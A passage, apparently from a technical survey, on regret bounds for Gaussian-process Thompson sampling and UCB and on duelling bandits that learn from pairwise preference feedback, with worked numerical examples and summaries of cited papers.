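Regret bounds for separate arms contain the number of arms, and those for linear rewards contain the number of features. Neither is useful for a GP on a continuum, where both are infinite. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, replaced them with the maximum information gain,

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac12 \ln\det\!\big(I + \lambda^{-1}K_T\big).$$

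The expression being maximised is the mutual information between $f$ and the $T$ rewards, or how much the rewards reduce uncertainty about $f$. It also equals a sum over rounds,

$$\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\!\big(1+\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\lambda\big),$$

so a measurement is informative to the extent that its result was uncertain beforehand. In the two-point example, the first measurement gives $\tfrac12\ln 11 \approx 1.20$. A second measurement at $x = 0$ adds only 0.32, whereas one at $x = 1$ adds 1.02.

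Finding the most informative set of points is NP-hard, but always measuring where the posterior variance is highest gains at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the maximum information. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed rewards, so one can run this procedure before the first experiment to compute a numerical bound on $\gamma_T$. General formulas use the kernel's eigenvalues, which describe how the prior variance is divided among independent patterns of variation. If a few patterns account for nearly all of the variance, the learner soon has little left to learn.

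| Kernel | Functions drawn from the prior | Growth of $\gamma_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear in $d$ features | $d\ln T$ |
| Squared exponential | Derivatives of every order | $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ |
| Matérn with parameter $\nu$ | Rougher for smaller $\nu$ | $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithms |

The Matérn rate is newer than the others. Srinivas and colleagues proved an exponent of $d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))$, which is 0.55 for $d = 2$ and $\nu = 5/2$. Sattar Vakili and colleagues lowered it in 2021, to 0.29 in the same case. Takeno and Iwazaki report a problem with the power of the logarithm in that result and use a slightly larger power, which leaves the power of $T$ unchanged.

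### Expected regret when the prior is right

If $f$ really comes from the GP, the proof needs only the identity from Russo and Van Roy's analysis of confidence bounds. Suppose there are $n$ points, and take the score

$$U_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad \beta_t = 2\ln(nt^2).$$

The expected regret of round $t$ is $\mathbb{E}[U_t(x_t) - f(x_t)] + \mathbb{E}[f(x^*) - U_t(x^*)]$. To bound the second term, note that $f(x)$ is normally distributed given the data, so the amount by which it exceeds $U_t(x)$ averages at most $0.4/(nt^2)$ at any one point $x$. These averages sum to less than 1 over all points and rounds. In the first term, $x_t$ is independent of $f$ given the data, so $f(x_t)$ averages $\mu_{t-1}(x_t)$ and the term equals $\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)]$.

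It remains to add up the posterior standard deviations at the points played. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most $\sqrt{T\sum_t \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}$. Since the variances never exceed 1 and the logarithm is concave,

$$\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t) \le \frac{\ln\!\big(1+\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\lambda\big)}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)},$$

and the numerators add up to at most $2\gamma_T$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\beta_T\,T\,\gamma_T}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}},$$

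which is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms. In the two-point example with 10,000 rounds, $\gamma_T$ is about 10.6 and the bound is about 1,840. Choosing at random would lose about 3,540 on average.

For a continuum of actions, the proof compares each point with its nearest neighbour on a grid that becomes finer each round. This works if functions drawn from the prior are unlikely to be very steep, as with the squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with $\nu > 2$. The number of grid points required makes $\beta_T$ grow in proportion to $d\ln T$. With a linear kernel, the bound is $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, as in the linear bandit. With a squared-exponential kernel, the dimension affects only the power of $\ln T$ and the constants.

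### A fixed reward function

The other branch of the theory treats $f$ as fixed and assumes that it is smooth in a sense determined by the kernel. Consider functions of the form $f(x) = \sum_i c_i k(x_i, x)$, and define the kernel norm by

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j).$$

These functions and their limits make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). In the two-point example, the posterior mean is $0.909\,k(0,x)$, which has a norm of 0.909. Functions that vary more over short distances have larger norms. For a linear kernel, the norm is the length of the parameter vector. The standard assumption is $\|f\|_k \le B$ for a known $B$.

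Neither the fixed-function setting nor the Bayesian one contains the other. If we draw $f$ from the GP, the smallest squared norm of any function that matches $f$ on $n$ points averages exactly $n$. On a grid of 1,000 points the norm is therefore about 32, and it keeps growing as the grid becomes finer. With a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel on a continuum, a function drawn from the prior has infinite norm with probability 1, so bounds for fixed functions exclude essentially every function that the prior generates. Conversely, functions with finite norm have a total prior probability of zero, so a bound on Bayesian regret gives no guarantee for any of them.

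Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, gave the first regret bound for Thompson sampling in the fixed setting. The GP is then only a tool for choosing actions, and the noise need not be normal as long as its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. They first proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu_{t-1}(x) - f(x)| \le \Big(B + R\sqrt{2(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}\Big)\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

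for all points and rounds at once. The estimate may thus be wrong by about $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$ posterior standard deviations, just as it may be wrong by about $\sqrt d$ of them in the linear bandit, and the remedy is the same. Their version of GP-TS multiplies the posterior standard deviation by nearly the same factor, with $2/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$. For $B = R = 1$, $\gamma_{t-1} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the draws are about 6.3 times as wide as the posterior.

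As long as this confidence bound holds, the inflated draw at the best point exceeds the true value there with a probability of at least about 5%. That is often enough for the regret to be at most a multiple of the summed standard deviations. The sum is again of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, but the inflation multiplies it by another $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Up to logarithms, regret is at most of order

$$\gamma_T\sqrt{dT}$$

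with high probability. The $\sqrt d$ appears because the algorithm picks from a grid of about $t^{2d}$ points, and the highest of that many draws overshoots by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\ln t}$. For the linear kernel, the bound becomes the familiar $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

For a Matérn kernel, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ has the exponent $\tfrac12 + d/(2\nu+d)$, which is at least 1 whenever $d \ge 2\nu$. The bound then exceeds the loss from playing badly in every round, so it guarantees nothing. The exponents of $T$ for $\nu = 5/2$ are:

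| Dimension $d$ | $\gamma_T$ | $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

The third column is also a limit on what any algorithm can achieve for fixed functions. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, hide a narrow bump of height $\varepsilon$ in an otherwise nearly flat function. The bound on the norm limits how narrow the bump can be, and for a Matérn kernel its width must be about $\varepsilon^{1/\nu}$. The bump could then be in about $\varepsilon^{-d/\nu}$ places, and checking each one takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy measurements. If $T$ is smaller than the product $\varepsilon^{-2-d/\nu}$, the learner usually fails to find the bump and loses about $\varepsilon$ per round. Choosing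 $\varepsilon = T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ makes this product equal to $T$ and gives a regret of order $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$, the same power of $T$ as $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. For the squared-exponential kernel, their lower bound is $\sqrt{T(\ln T)^{d/2}}$, which is already close to the upper bounds.

Shekhar and Javidi (2022) point out in *Instance-Dependent Regret Analysis of Kernelized Bandits* that a more complicated UCB method, SupKernelUCB, attains the Matérn limit up to logarithmic factors. The simpler GP-UCB plays the point with the highest value of $\mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. Its fixed-function bound was also $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ until Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) proved sublinear regret for Matérn kernels in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*.

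GP-TS has not had a comparable improvement. Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, treat the inflation as tempering with a power $\alpha$, as in the linear bandit. They need $1/\alpha$ to be about as large as $\gamma_T$, which matches Chowdhury and Gopalan's inflation. Their proof does not need the grid, but the exponent for Matérn kernels is still $(2\nu+3d)/(4\nu+2d) = \tfrac12 + d/(2\nu+d)$.

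The new proof also relies on the doubtful condition that the prior average of $\exp\big((1-\alpha)\|f\|_k^2\big)$ is finite, although functions drawn from a GP with these kernels have infinite norm. Roy and colleagues say that GP-TS already attains the best possible rate and credit this to Vakili and colleagues' work on information gain. The rate they quote is the one $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ gives, so the remark seems to apply to the Bayesian setting. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, which a better estimate of $\gamma_T$ does not remove.

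Chowdhury and Gopalan's experiments suggest that the full inflation is often unnecessary. On artificial functions, with the inflation set according to the theory, GP-TS did reasonably well but had higher regret than their improved version of GP-UCB. On readings from 54 temperature sensors, GP-TS did best of all the methods, but for this test they set the information gain to 1 by cross-validation, which makes the draws much narrower.

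### Close to $\sqrt T$ for typical functions

The Bayesian bound $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ is also pessimistic, because $\gamma_T$ is the most information the learner could gain by spreading its measurements over the whole region. A learner looking for a maximum doesn't do this for long. If it played the same point in all 10,000 rounds with a noise variance of 0.1, its information gain would be only $\tfrac12\ln(1+10^5) \approx 5.8$.

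*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) turned this observation into a proof for GP-UCB. With high probability, a function drawn from a sufficiently smooth GP has a single highest peak, a clear gap between it and every other local maximum, and values that fall off at least quadratically near it. The older bound shows that the average regret per round tends to zero, so most plays are close to the peak. The information gain from a small neighbourhood is smaller than $\gamma_T$, which gives a better regret bound. The better bound then implies that the plays are even closer to the peak.

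The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt T\ln T$ for the squared-exponential kernel and $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for Matérn kernels with $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$. With $\nu = 5/2$, this condition holds only in one dimension. The argument does not help in the fixed setting, because the hardest function for a given horizon has such a low peak that a learner can satisfy the older bound without finding the peak.

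Takeno and Iwazaki extended the result to GP-TS and replaced the condition with $\nu > 2$ in any dimension. Their proof sorts the rounds by regret, using a decreasing series of cutoffs $\Delta_1 > \Delta_2 > \dots$, and shows that each group of rounds adds only about $\sqrt T$ in total. Up to logarithms, the first cutoff is $T^{-\nu/(2(\nu+d))}$. Knowing that regret is below $\Delta_i$ places the learner within a distance of about $\sqrt{\Delta_i}$ of the peak, which allows the next cutoff to be

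$$\Delta_{i+1} = T^{-\frac{\nu}{2(\nu+d)}}\,\Delta_i^{\frac{\nu d}{2(\nu+d)}}.$$

The process can stop at $T^{-1/\nu}$, when the neighbourhood is so small that its information gain no longer grows as a power of $T$. For $\nu = 5/2$ and $d = 2$, this target is $T^{-0.4}$. The first cutoff is $T^{-0.28}$ and the second would be $T^{-0.43}$, which is already below the target. In general, if $\Delta_i = T^{-a_i}$, the exponents $a_i$ exceed $1/\nu$ after finitely many steps exactly when $(\nu-2)(\nu+d) > 0$. Since $\nu + d$ is positive, this gives the condition $\nu > 2$, which excludes the widely used values $\nu = 1/2$ and $\nu = 3/2$.

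The constants in these bounds depend on the reward function drawn from the prior, for instance on how sharp its highest peak is and how far that peak rises above the second-highest. GP-UCB and GP-TS don't require these constants as inputs, but nobody has worked out how quickly the constants worsen for unusual functions. So although the bounds hold with high probability, they don't yet imply a better bound on expected regret.

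### Counting only the bad rounds

Someone looking for a good alloy may be satisfied with any composition within a tolerance $\Delta$ of the best. Lenient regret counts only the rounds in which the shortfall is at least $\Delta$. An ordinary regret bound limits the number of such rounds to about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}/\Delta$, which grows at least like $\sqrt T$. Takeno and Iwazaki found a bound for GP-TS that grows much more slowly.

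In a bad round, the regret divided by $\Delta$ is at least 1, and so is its square. The number of bad rounds is therefore at most the sum of their squared regrets divided by $\Delta^2$. On average, the squared regrets add up to at most about $\beta_T$ times the summed posterior variances, and over $N$ rounds these variances add up to at most a multiple of $\gamma_N$. This gives roughly

$$N \le \frac{\beta_T\,\gamma_N}{\Delta^2},$$

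and because $\gamma_N$ grows more slowly than $N$, the inequality puts a ceiling on $N$. (The full proof needs more care, because the chosen point and the best point no longer have the same distribution once we look only at bad rounds.) For the squared-exponential kernel, the expected number of bad rounds is at most of order $\beta_T(\ln T)^{d+1}/\Delta^2$. For Matérn kernels, it is of order $\Delta^{-2-d/\nu}$ times a power of $\ln T$. Halving the tolerance thus multiplies the first bound by 4, and the second by about 7 when $\nu = 5/2$ and $d = 2$. Takeno and Iwazaki describe these as the first bounds on expected lenient regret for any Bayesian optimisation algorithm.

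### Rare and very large losses

An expected regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ implies only that regret stays below about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}/\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$. GP-UCB has a much better guarantee, in which $1/\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Takeno and Iwazaki narrowed the difference by bounding the average squared regret:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T^2] = O(T\gamma_T\ln T), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_T = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{T\gamma_T\ln T}{\delta}}\right)$$

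with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty for certainty falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10.

They also proved that GP-TS can never match GP-UCB here. Their example has two arms whose expected rewards have prior mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 1/2, with noise of variance 1. Suppose arm 1 is extraordinarily good, with $f(1) \ge 4\sqrt{\ln T}$, and arm 2 is better still by at least 1. If the learner starts with arm 1 and its first $t$ rewards average $\bar y$, its posterior means are

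$$\frac{t\,\bar y}{t+1} \;\text{ for arm 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{t\,\bar y}{2(t+1)} \;\text{ for arm 2}.$$

Because the correlation is 1/2, the learner expects arm 2 to be only about half as good. This estimate is badly wrong here, although it follows correctly from the learner's prior and is usually right.

With $T = 10{,}000$, the threshold $4\sqrt{\ln T}$ is about 12.1. After ten plays of arm 1 with an average reward of 12.1, the learner's estimates are about 11.0 for arm 1 and 5.5 for arm 2. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.88, so the learner tries arm 2 with a probability below one in a billion. Further plays of arm 1 don't help, because they only lower this standard deviation towards $\sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.87$. The learner will probably play arm 1 in at least half the rounds, losing at least 1 each time.

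The proof multiplies three probabilities. The reward function has the required form with probability of at least a constant times $T^{-17}$. The average noise stays above $-1$ throughout the first half of the game with at least a constant probability. Given both, the learner chooses arm 1 in every one of those rounds with probability at least $2^{-11}$. The result is

$$\Pr\big(R_T \ge T/2\big) \ge \frac{c}{T^{17}}$$

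for some constant $c > 0$. Now suppose that GP-TS had a regret bound of order $\sqrt T\,\ln(1/\delta)$, up to powers of $\ln T$. If we set $\delta$ just below $c/T^{17}$, then $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only about $17\ln T$. Regret would have to stay far below $T/2$ except with a probability smaller than $c/T^{17}$, which contradicts the inequality.

Takeno and Iwazaki call this a purely theoretical limitation. For $T = 10{,}000$, $T^{-17}$ is $10^{-68}$, so nobody will ever observe the event, and GP-TS often performs very well in practice. But the exponent 17 comes from this construction, and large regret is probably much more likely than $T^{-17}$. For fixed arms with normal rewards, Fan and Glynn's tail of about $1/x$ means that the probability of regret exceeding a fixed fraction of $T$ falls only about as fast as $1/T$. If the same holds on average over a GP prior, the factor $1/\sqrt\delta$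 in the new upper bound is close to the best possible, since that bound is already of order $T$ at $\delta = 1/T$. Takeno and Iwazaki leave the best dependence on $\delta$ open.

Takeno and Iwazaki's lower bound also conflicts with two 2025 papers by Jasmine Bayrooti and colleagues on reinforcement learning with GPs, which report a bound that is logarithmic in $1/\delta$. Those papers follow Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof but assume that $f$ comes from the prior, and Takeno and Iwazaki suspect that one step of the proof fails when $f$ is random. They expect that inflating the posterior would repair it and give a regret of about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T\ln(T/\delta)}$, but they have not proved this. They also doubt that the newer results would easily carry over to an inflated version, because the standard proof for it has an error term of order $\sqrt T$, which is too large for the lenient-regret bound.

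### Is $\sqrt T$ the limit?

When $f$ comes from a GP in one dimension, no algorithm can have expected regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Scarlett (2018) proved this in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* and also gave an algorithm that eliminates regions that cannot contain the maximum and has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Iwazaki notes that this algorithm requires advance knowledge of such things as how sharp the peak is, which is rarely realistic.

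A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt T$ comes from. Suppose the learner knows everything about a quadratic peak of curvature $c$ except its exact location. Playing at a distance $s$ from the peak adds $cs^2$ to the regret. Because the function has slope $2cs$ there, the observation also adds $4c^2s^2/\lambda$ to the precision of the location estimate. Each unit of regret therefore adds $4c/\lambda$ to the precision, so a learner with regret $R$ so far has a precision of only about $4cR/\lambda$. The remaining error in the location adds at least about $\lambda/(4R)$ to the regret in the next round. Regret that grows at a rate of $\lambda/(4R)$ reaches $\sqrt{\lambda T/2}$ after $T$ rounds, or about 22 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$.

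Scarlett's lower bound applies to expected regret, whereas the new upper bounds hold with high probability. Iwazaki conjectures that the upper bounds are nearly optimal, but the step of Scarlett's proof that handles mutual information seems to work only for expectations. For expected regret, the best general upper bound for GP-TS is still $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. In one dimension with $\nu = 5/2$, the true rate is therefore between $T^{0.5}$ and $T^{0.58}$, depending on how much rare functions with nearly flat or nearly tied peaks add to the expected regret.

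## What is lost when people compare two options instead of scoring one?

In the results so far, the learner sees a numerical score after every action. In the duelling bandit problem, it chooses two actions and gets only one bit of information, which is the option a person preferred. Theorists have proved that using comparisons instead of scores need not change how regret grows with the horizon, but the algorithm with the best proven guarantee for smooth utilities is not a form of Thompson sampling.

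### One bit for two choices

In round $t$ the learner picks actions $a_t$ and $a_t'$, and a rater chooses the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first action wins with probability $s(f(a_t)-f(a_t'))$, where $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. The usual regret averages the shortfalls of the two actions:

$$R_T(f) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f(a^*) - \tfrac12\big(f(a_t)+f(a_t')\big)\Big].$$

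If the best action has a utility of 2 and the learner compares actions with utilities of 1 and 0, the round's regret is 1.5, the average of the two shortfalls. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) measures regret in win probabilities instead. It averages the amounts by which the best action's chance of beating each chosen action exceeds 1/2, which gives 0.31 here. If utilities never differ by more than 10, this measure is always between about 1/20 and 1/4 of the utility-based regret, so both grow at the same rate.

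Regret stops growing only when both chosen arms are the best one, so a good learner must end up comparing the best arm with itself. Wu and Liu (2016) point out in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* that such a comparison gives no information. An ordinary bandit learner learns about an arm every time it plays it, but a badly designed duelling learner could compare an inferior arm with itself indefinitely and learn nothing.

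Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to $f$. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, they also cannot reveal a different constant added for each prompt. These constants cancel in the regret, but the learner cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the best option is any good. It can recover the scale of $f$ only because the model fixes the steepness of the logistic curve. If the steepness were unknown, doubling all utilities and halving the steepness would give the same choice probabilities and the same best action, but double the regret.

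The Bradley–Terry model also lets us calculate how much information a comparison loses. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model fits a rater who privately gives each option a score with Gumbel-distributed noise and reports only which score is higher. In a large sample, seeing each pair of scores would add 1/2 to the precision (one divided by the variance) of the learner's estimate of the utility difference $u$. Seeing only the choice adds $s(u)(1-s(u))$. For evenly matched options this is 1/4, so the learner loses half of the information. When the utilities differ by 10, it is 1/22,028, because the better option wins almost every time and would also do so if the difference were 9 or 11.

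Theorists write $\kappa$ for the largest value of $1/\big(s(u)(1-s(u))\big)$ over all pairs of actions. If utilities span the range from $-B$ to $B$, then

$$\kappa = \big(e^{B}+e^{-B}\big)^2,$$

which is 9.5 for $B = 1$ and 22,028 for $B = 5$. Much of the theory of learning from comparisons is about keeping this number out of the regret bound.

### Winners without a utility scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single utility, which strongly constrains the choices it can describe. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1. Real preferences can break even the weaker rule that A should beat C more often than not. Suppose a third of raters rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons.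 The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same utility and predicts that each option wins half of its comparisons against each of the others.

With a finite number of arms, a learner can estimate each probability $p_{ij}$ that arm $i$ beats arm $j$ without using $f$. It then needs another definition of the best arm. A Condorcet winner beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. If a utility function exists and one arm has the highest utility, that arm is the Condorcet winner, but the three raters' cycle has no Condorcet winner. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other arms. At least one always exists, and in the cycle all three options are Copeland winners.

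Wu and Liu define regret in terms of Copeland scores. An arm's score is the share of the other arms that it beats, and the regret in each round is the difference between the highest score and the average score of the two chosen arms. This measure ignores the margin of each win. In an example based on theirs, arm 1 beats each of four others 50.1% of the time, while arm 2 narrowly loses to arm 1 but always beats the other three. Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other arm more often than not. Arm 2 is the Borda winner because it has the best record against a randomly chosen opponent, winning 87.5% of the time compared with 50.1% for arm 1. Wu and Liu concede that arm 2 may be the more appropriate choice. Under a single utility scale this conflict cannot arise, because the arm with the highest utility is the Copeland, Condorcet and Borda winner.

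### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu's algorithm keeps a separate Beta posterior for each pair of arms. Let $B_{ij}$ be the number of times arm $i$ has beaten arm $j$. Each round has four steps:

1. For every pair, calculate the share of comparisons that arm $i$ has won, plus and minus $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/(B_{ij}+B_{ji})}$. For each arm, count the opponents against which the upper limit exceeds 1/2, and keep only the arms with the highest count.
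2. Draw a win probability for every pair from Beta($B_{ij}+1$, $B_{ji}+1$). The first arm is the one among those kept that beats the most opponents in this draw.
3. Draw new win probabilities for every other arm against the first arm, and give the first arm itself a value of 1/2. The second arm is the one with the highest value, leaving out arms whose lower limit against the first arm exceeds 1/2.
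4. Ask for the comparison and update the counts.

The value of 1/2 in step 3 lets the learner stop comparing different arms. Suppose there are two arms, A has beaten B three times and lost once, and step 2 has picked A. B's chance of beating A has the posterior Beta(2, 4), so a draw from it exceeds 1/2 with probability $6/32$, or about 19%. Otherwise, the algorithm compares A with itself. As evidence against B accumulates, the algorithm compares A with B less often.

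The confidence limits in step 1 deal with cases like the example with five arms. In most draws, arm 2 beats nearly all its opponents, while arm 1 beats each opponent in only about half the draws. Without the limits, the algorithm would therefore keep choosing arm 2 first. With them, it drops arm 2 once it has enough evidence that arm 1 beats it. Gathering that evidence would still take millions of comparisons, because arm 1 wins by a small margin.

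If no pair is exactly evenly matched and $\alpha > 1/2$, then for every $\epsilon > 0$ the expected Copeland regret is at most

$$\sum_{i,j:\;p_{ij}<1/2}\left[\frac{4\alpha\ln T}{\Delta_{ij}^2} + (1+\epsilon)\frac{\ln T}{d(p_{ij},\tfrac12)}\right] + O\!\left(\frac{K^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance of $p_{ij}$ from 1/2 and $d$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wu and Liu describe this as the first theoretical bound for Thompson sampling in duelling bandits, and no algorithm can improve on the logarithmic growth in $T$. The second term comes from the random draws. Once the algorithm has fixed the first arm, a weaker challenger is like an inferior arm in an ordinary bandit whose best arm has a known success rate of 1/2. The first term comes from the confidence limits and is usually larger. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and a 60–40 split in every pair, the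 two terms add up to more than 100,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. The theorem is therefore informative only over much longer horizons.

The sum runs over all pairs, so the bound grows as $K^2\ln T$. When there is a Condorcet winner, and in most practical cases without one, Wu and Liu reduce it to order $K\ln T + K^2\ln\ln T$. The first bound implies that the algorithm picks an inferior arm as the first of the two in only about $\ln T$ rounds. Within those rounds, choosing the second arm is a bandit problem, and the algorithm soon settles on the opponent that beats the first arm most often. The number of comparisons with all other opponents therefore grows only as $\ln\ln T$.

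### Linear utilities

Counting wins for each pair is impractical with many arms, since 1,000 arms form 499,500 pairs. It is impossible when the options change every round, as answers do when each prompt is new. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) instead assume that utility is linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the answer. Their algorithm draws two parameter vectors independently and shows the rater the best answer under each.

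The draws do not come from the ordinary posterior. Li and colleagues adapt Zhang's bonus for reward functions that promise high rewards. If $y_t$ is 1 when the rater prefers $a_t$ and $-1$ otherwise, the loss for the first draw is

$$L_t(\theta) = \eta\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_t\langle\theta,\,a_t-a_t'\rangle}\big) - \lambda\max_{b}\,\langle\theta,\,b-a_t'\rangle,$$

and the algorithm weights each $\theta$ by its prior density times $e^{-\sum_t L_t(\theta)}$. The loss for the second draw has $a_t$ in place of $a_t'$ in the last term. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, this would be the exact Bradley–Terry posterior. The theorem uses $\eta = 1/4$, which tempers the likelihood so that each comparison counts as a quarter of one.

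Unlike Zhang's bonus, this one depends on the candidate's score for its top-rated answer minus its score for the opponent that the learner actually showed. Without the subtraction, a candidate could increase its bonus by rating every answer higher by the same amount, which comparisons cannot detect. The subtraction also removes terms that Li and colleagues found hard to analyse. Their proof then relies on the independence of the two draws. Given the data, the opponent $a_t'$ depends only on the second draw, so it carries no information about the first.

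The expected regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for every fixed parameter of length at most $B$. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in general. UCB methods for comparisons already had the same rate. The theorem assumes that the linear and Bradley–Terry models are correct, that feature vectors have length at most 1, that the logarithm of the prior density has a bounded slope, and that the learner can sample exactly from the modified distribution.

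The bound also contains a factor of $10e^B$, and $e^B$ is almost exactly $\sqrt\kappa$. For $d = 10$, $B = 1$, a uniform prior and 10,000 rounds, the full bound is about 257,000, while the largest possible regret is 20,000. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 4.5 million rounds. Increasing $B$ from 1 to 5 raises the factor $e^B$ alone from 2.7 to 148.

In simulations of 2,500 rounds with 32 arms and 5, 10 or 15 features, Li and colleagues' method performed far better than its bound guarantees and had much lower regret than four methods based on confidence bounds. It also did well with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the bonus and leaves Thompson sampling with two independent draws. Li and colleagues left the analysis of this simpler method to future work.

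Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, replace the linear utility with a neural network. Their Thompson method picks the first action greedily and uses random draws only for the second. They prove regret of order $\kappa\tilde d\sqrt T$, where $\tilde d$ measures the effective number of parameters. The bound is useful only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The proof covers networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Ignoring logarithms, its approximation error is proportional to $m^{-1/6}T^{4/3}$ for a network of width $m$, so reducing the error to $1/T$ requires a width of order $T^{14}$. Their experiments used networks of width 50.

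### Gaussian-process models of preference

A GP prior avoids both the linear assumption and the enormous network, but comparisons make the posterior harder to work with. For the points $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ from the earlier example, with a squared-exponential kernel and $\ell = 1$, the prior on $f(1) - f(0)$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $2 - 2\times0.607 \approx 0.787$. If $x = 1$ wins a comparison, Bayes' rule multiplies this normal density by the logistic curve. The resulting posterior is skewed, with mean 0.34 and variance 0.67, and is no longer in a standard family. Scoring both points with a noise variance of 0.1 would have reduced the variance to 0.16. Most of that difference is due to the noise of Bradley–Terry raters, since scores as noisy as the raters' private ones would still leave a variance of about 0.6.

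Pásztor and colleagues do not compute the posterior. They fit the utility by minimising the logistic loss on the comparisons plus a penalty on the kernel norm, which a computer can do reliably because the problem is convex. To measure uncertainty, they use the duelling kernel, which is the covariance between two differences in utility, $f(x)-f(x')$ and $f(z)-f(z')$:

$$k^{\Delta}\big((x,x'),(z,z')\big) = k(x,z) - k(x,z') - k(x',z) + k(x',z').$$

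The uncertainty about a pair has the same formula as the GP variance, with the duelling kernel $k^\Delta$ in place of $k$ and the noise variance multiplied by $\kappa$. A function's norm does not change when we express it through differences. The eigenvalues of the duelling kernel are exactly twice those of the original, so the maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ grows at the same rate for pairs as for single points.

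Two 2017 papers, one by Javier González and colleagues and the other by Yanan Sui and colleagues, used Thompson sampling from GP models of preference to choose comparisons, long before anyone had a regret bound for such models. Pásztor and colleagues list both methods as lacking theoretical guarantees. According to *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (2021), no earlier work had bounded cumulative regret for kernel models unless the utility was concave. Some later proofs assumed that an action's chance of beating a random opponent is a smooth function with bounded norm, which effectively turns the problem back into ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

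The first bounds without such a shortcut came in 2024. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, keep one action from the previous round and choose as its opponent the action with the best optimistic chance of beating it. Pásztor and colleagues choose the two actions together, as in a game between a leader and a follower. The leader picks the action whose guaranteed advantage over its toughest opponent is largest, and the follower picks that opponent. Kayal and colleagues improved on both bounds a year later. The table gives the three bounds, up to logarithms and constant factors, and the power of $T$ for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$:

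| Method | Regret bound | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | $(T\gamma_T)^{3/4}$ | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Pásztor and colleagues | $\kappa^2\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Kayal and colleagues | $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

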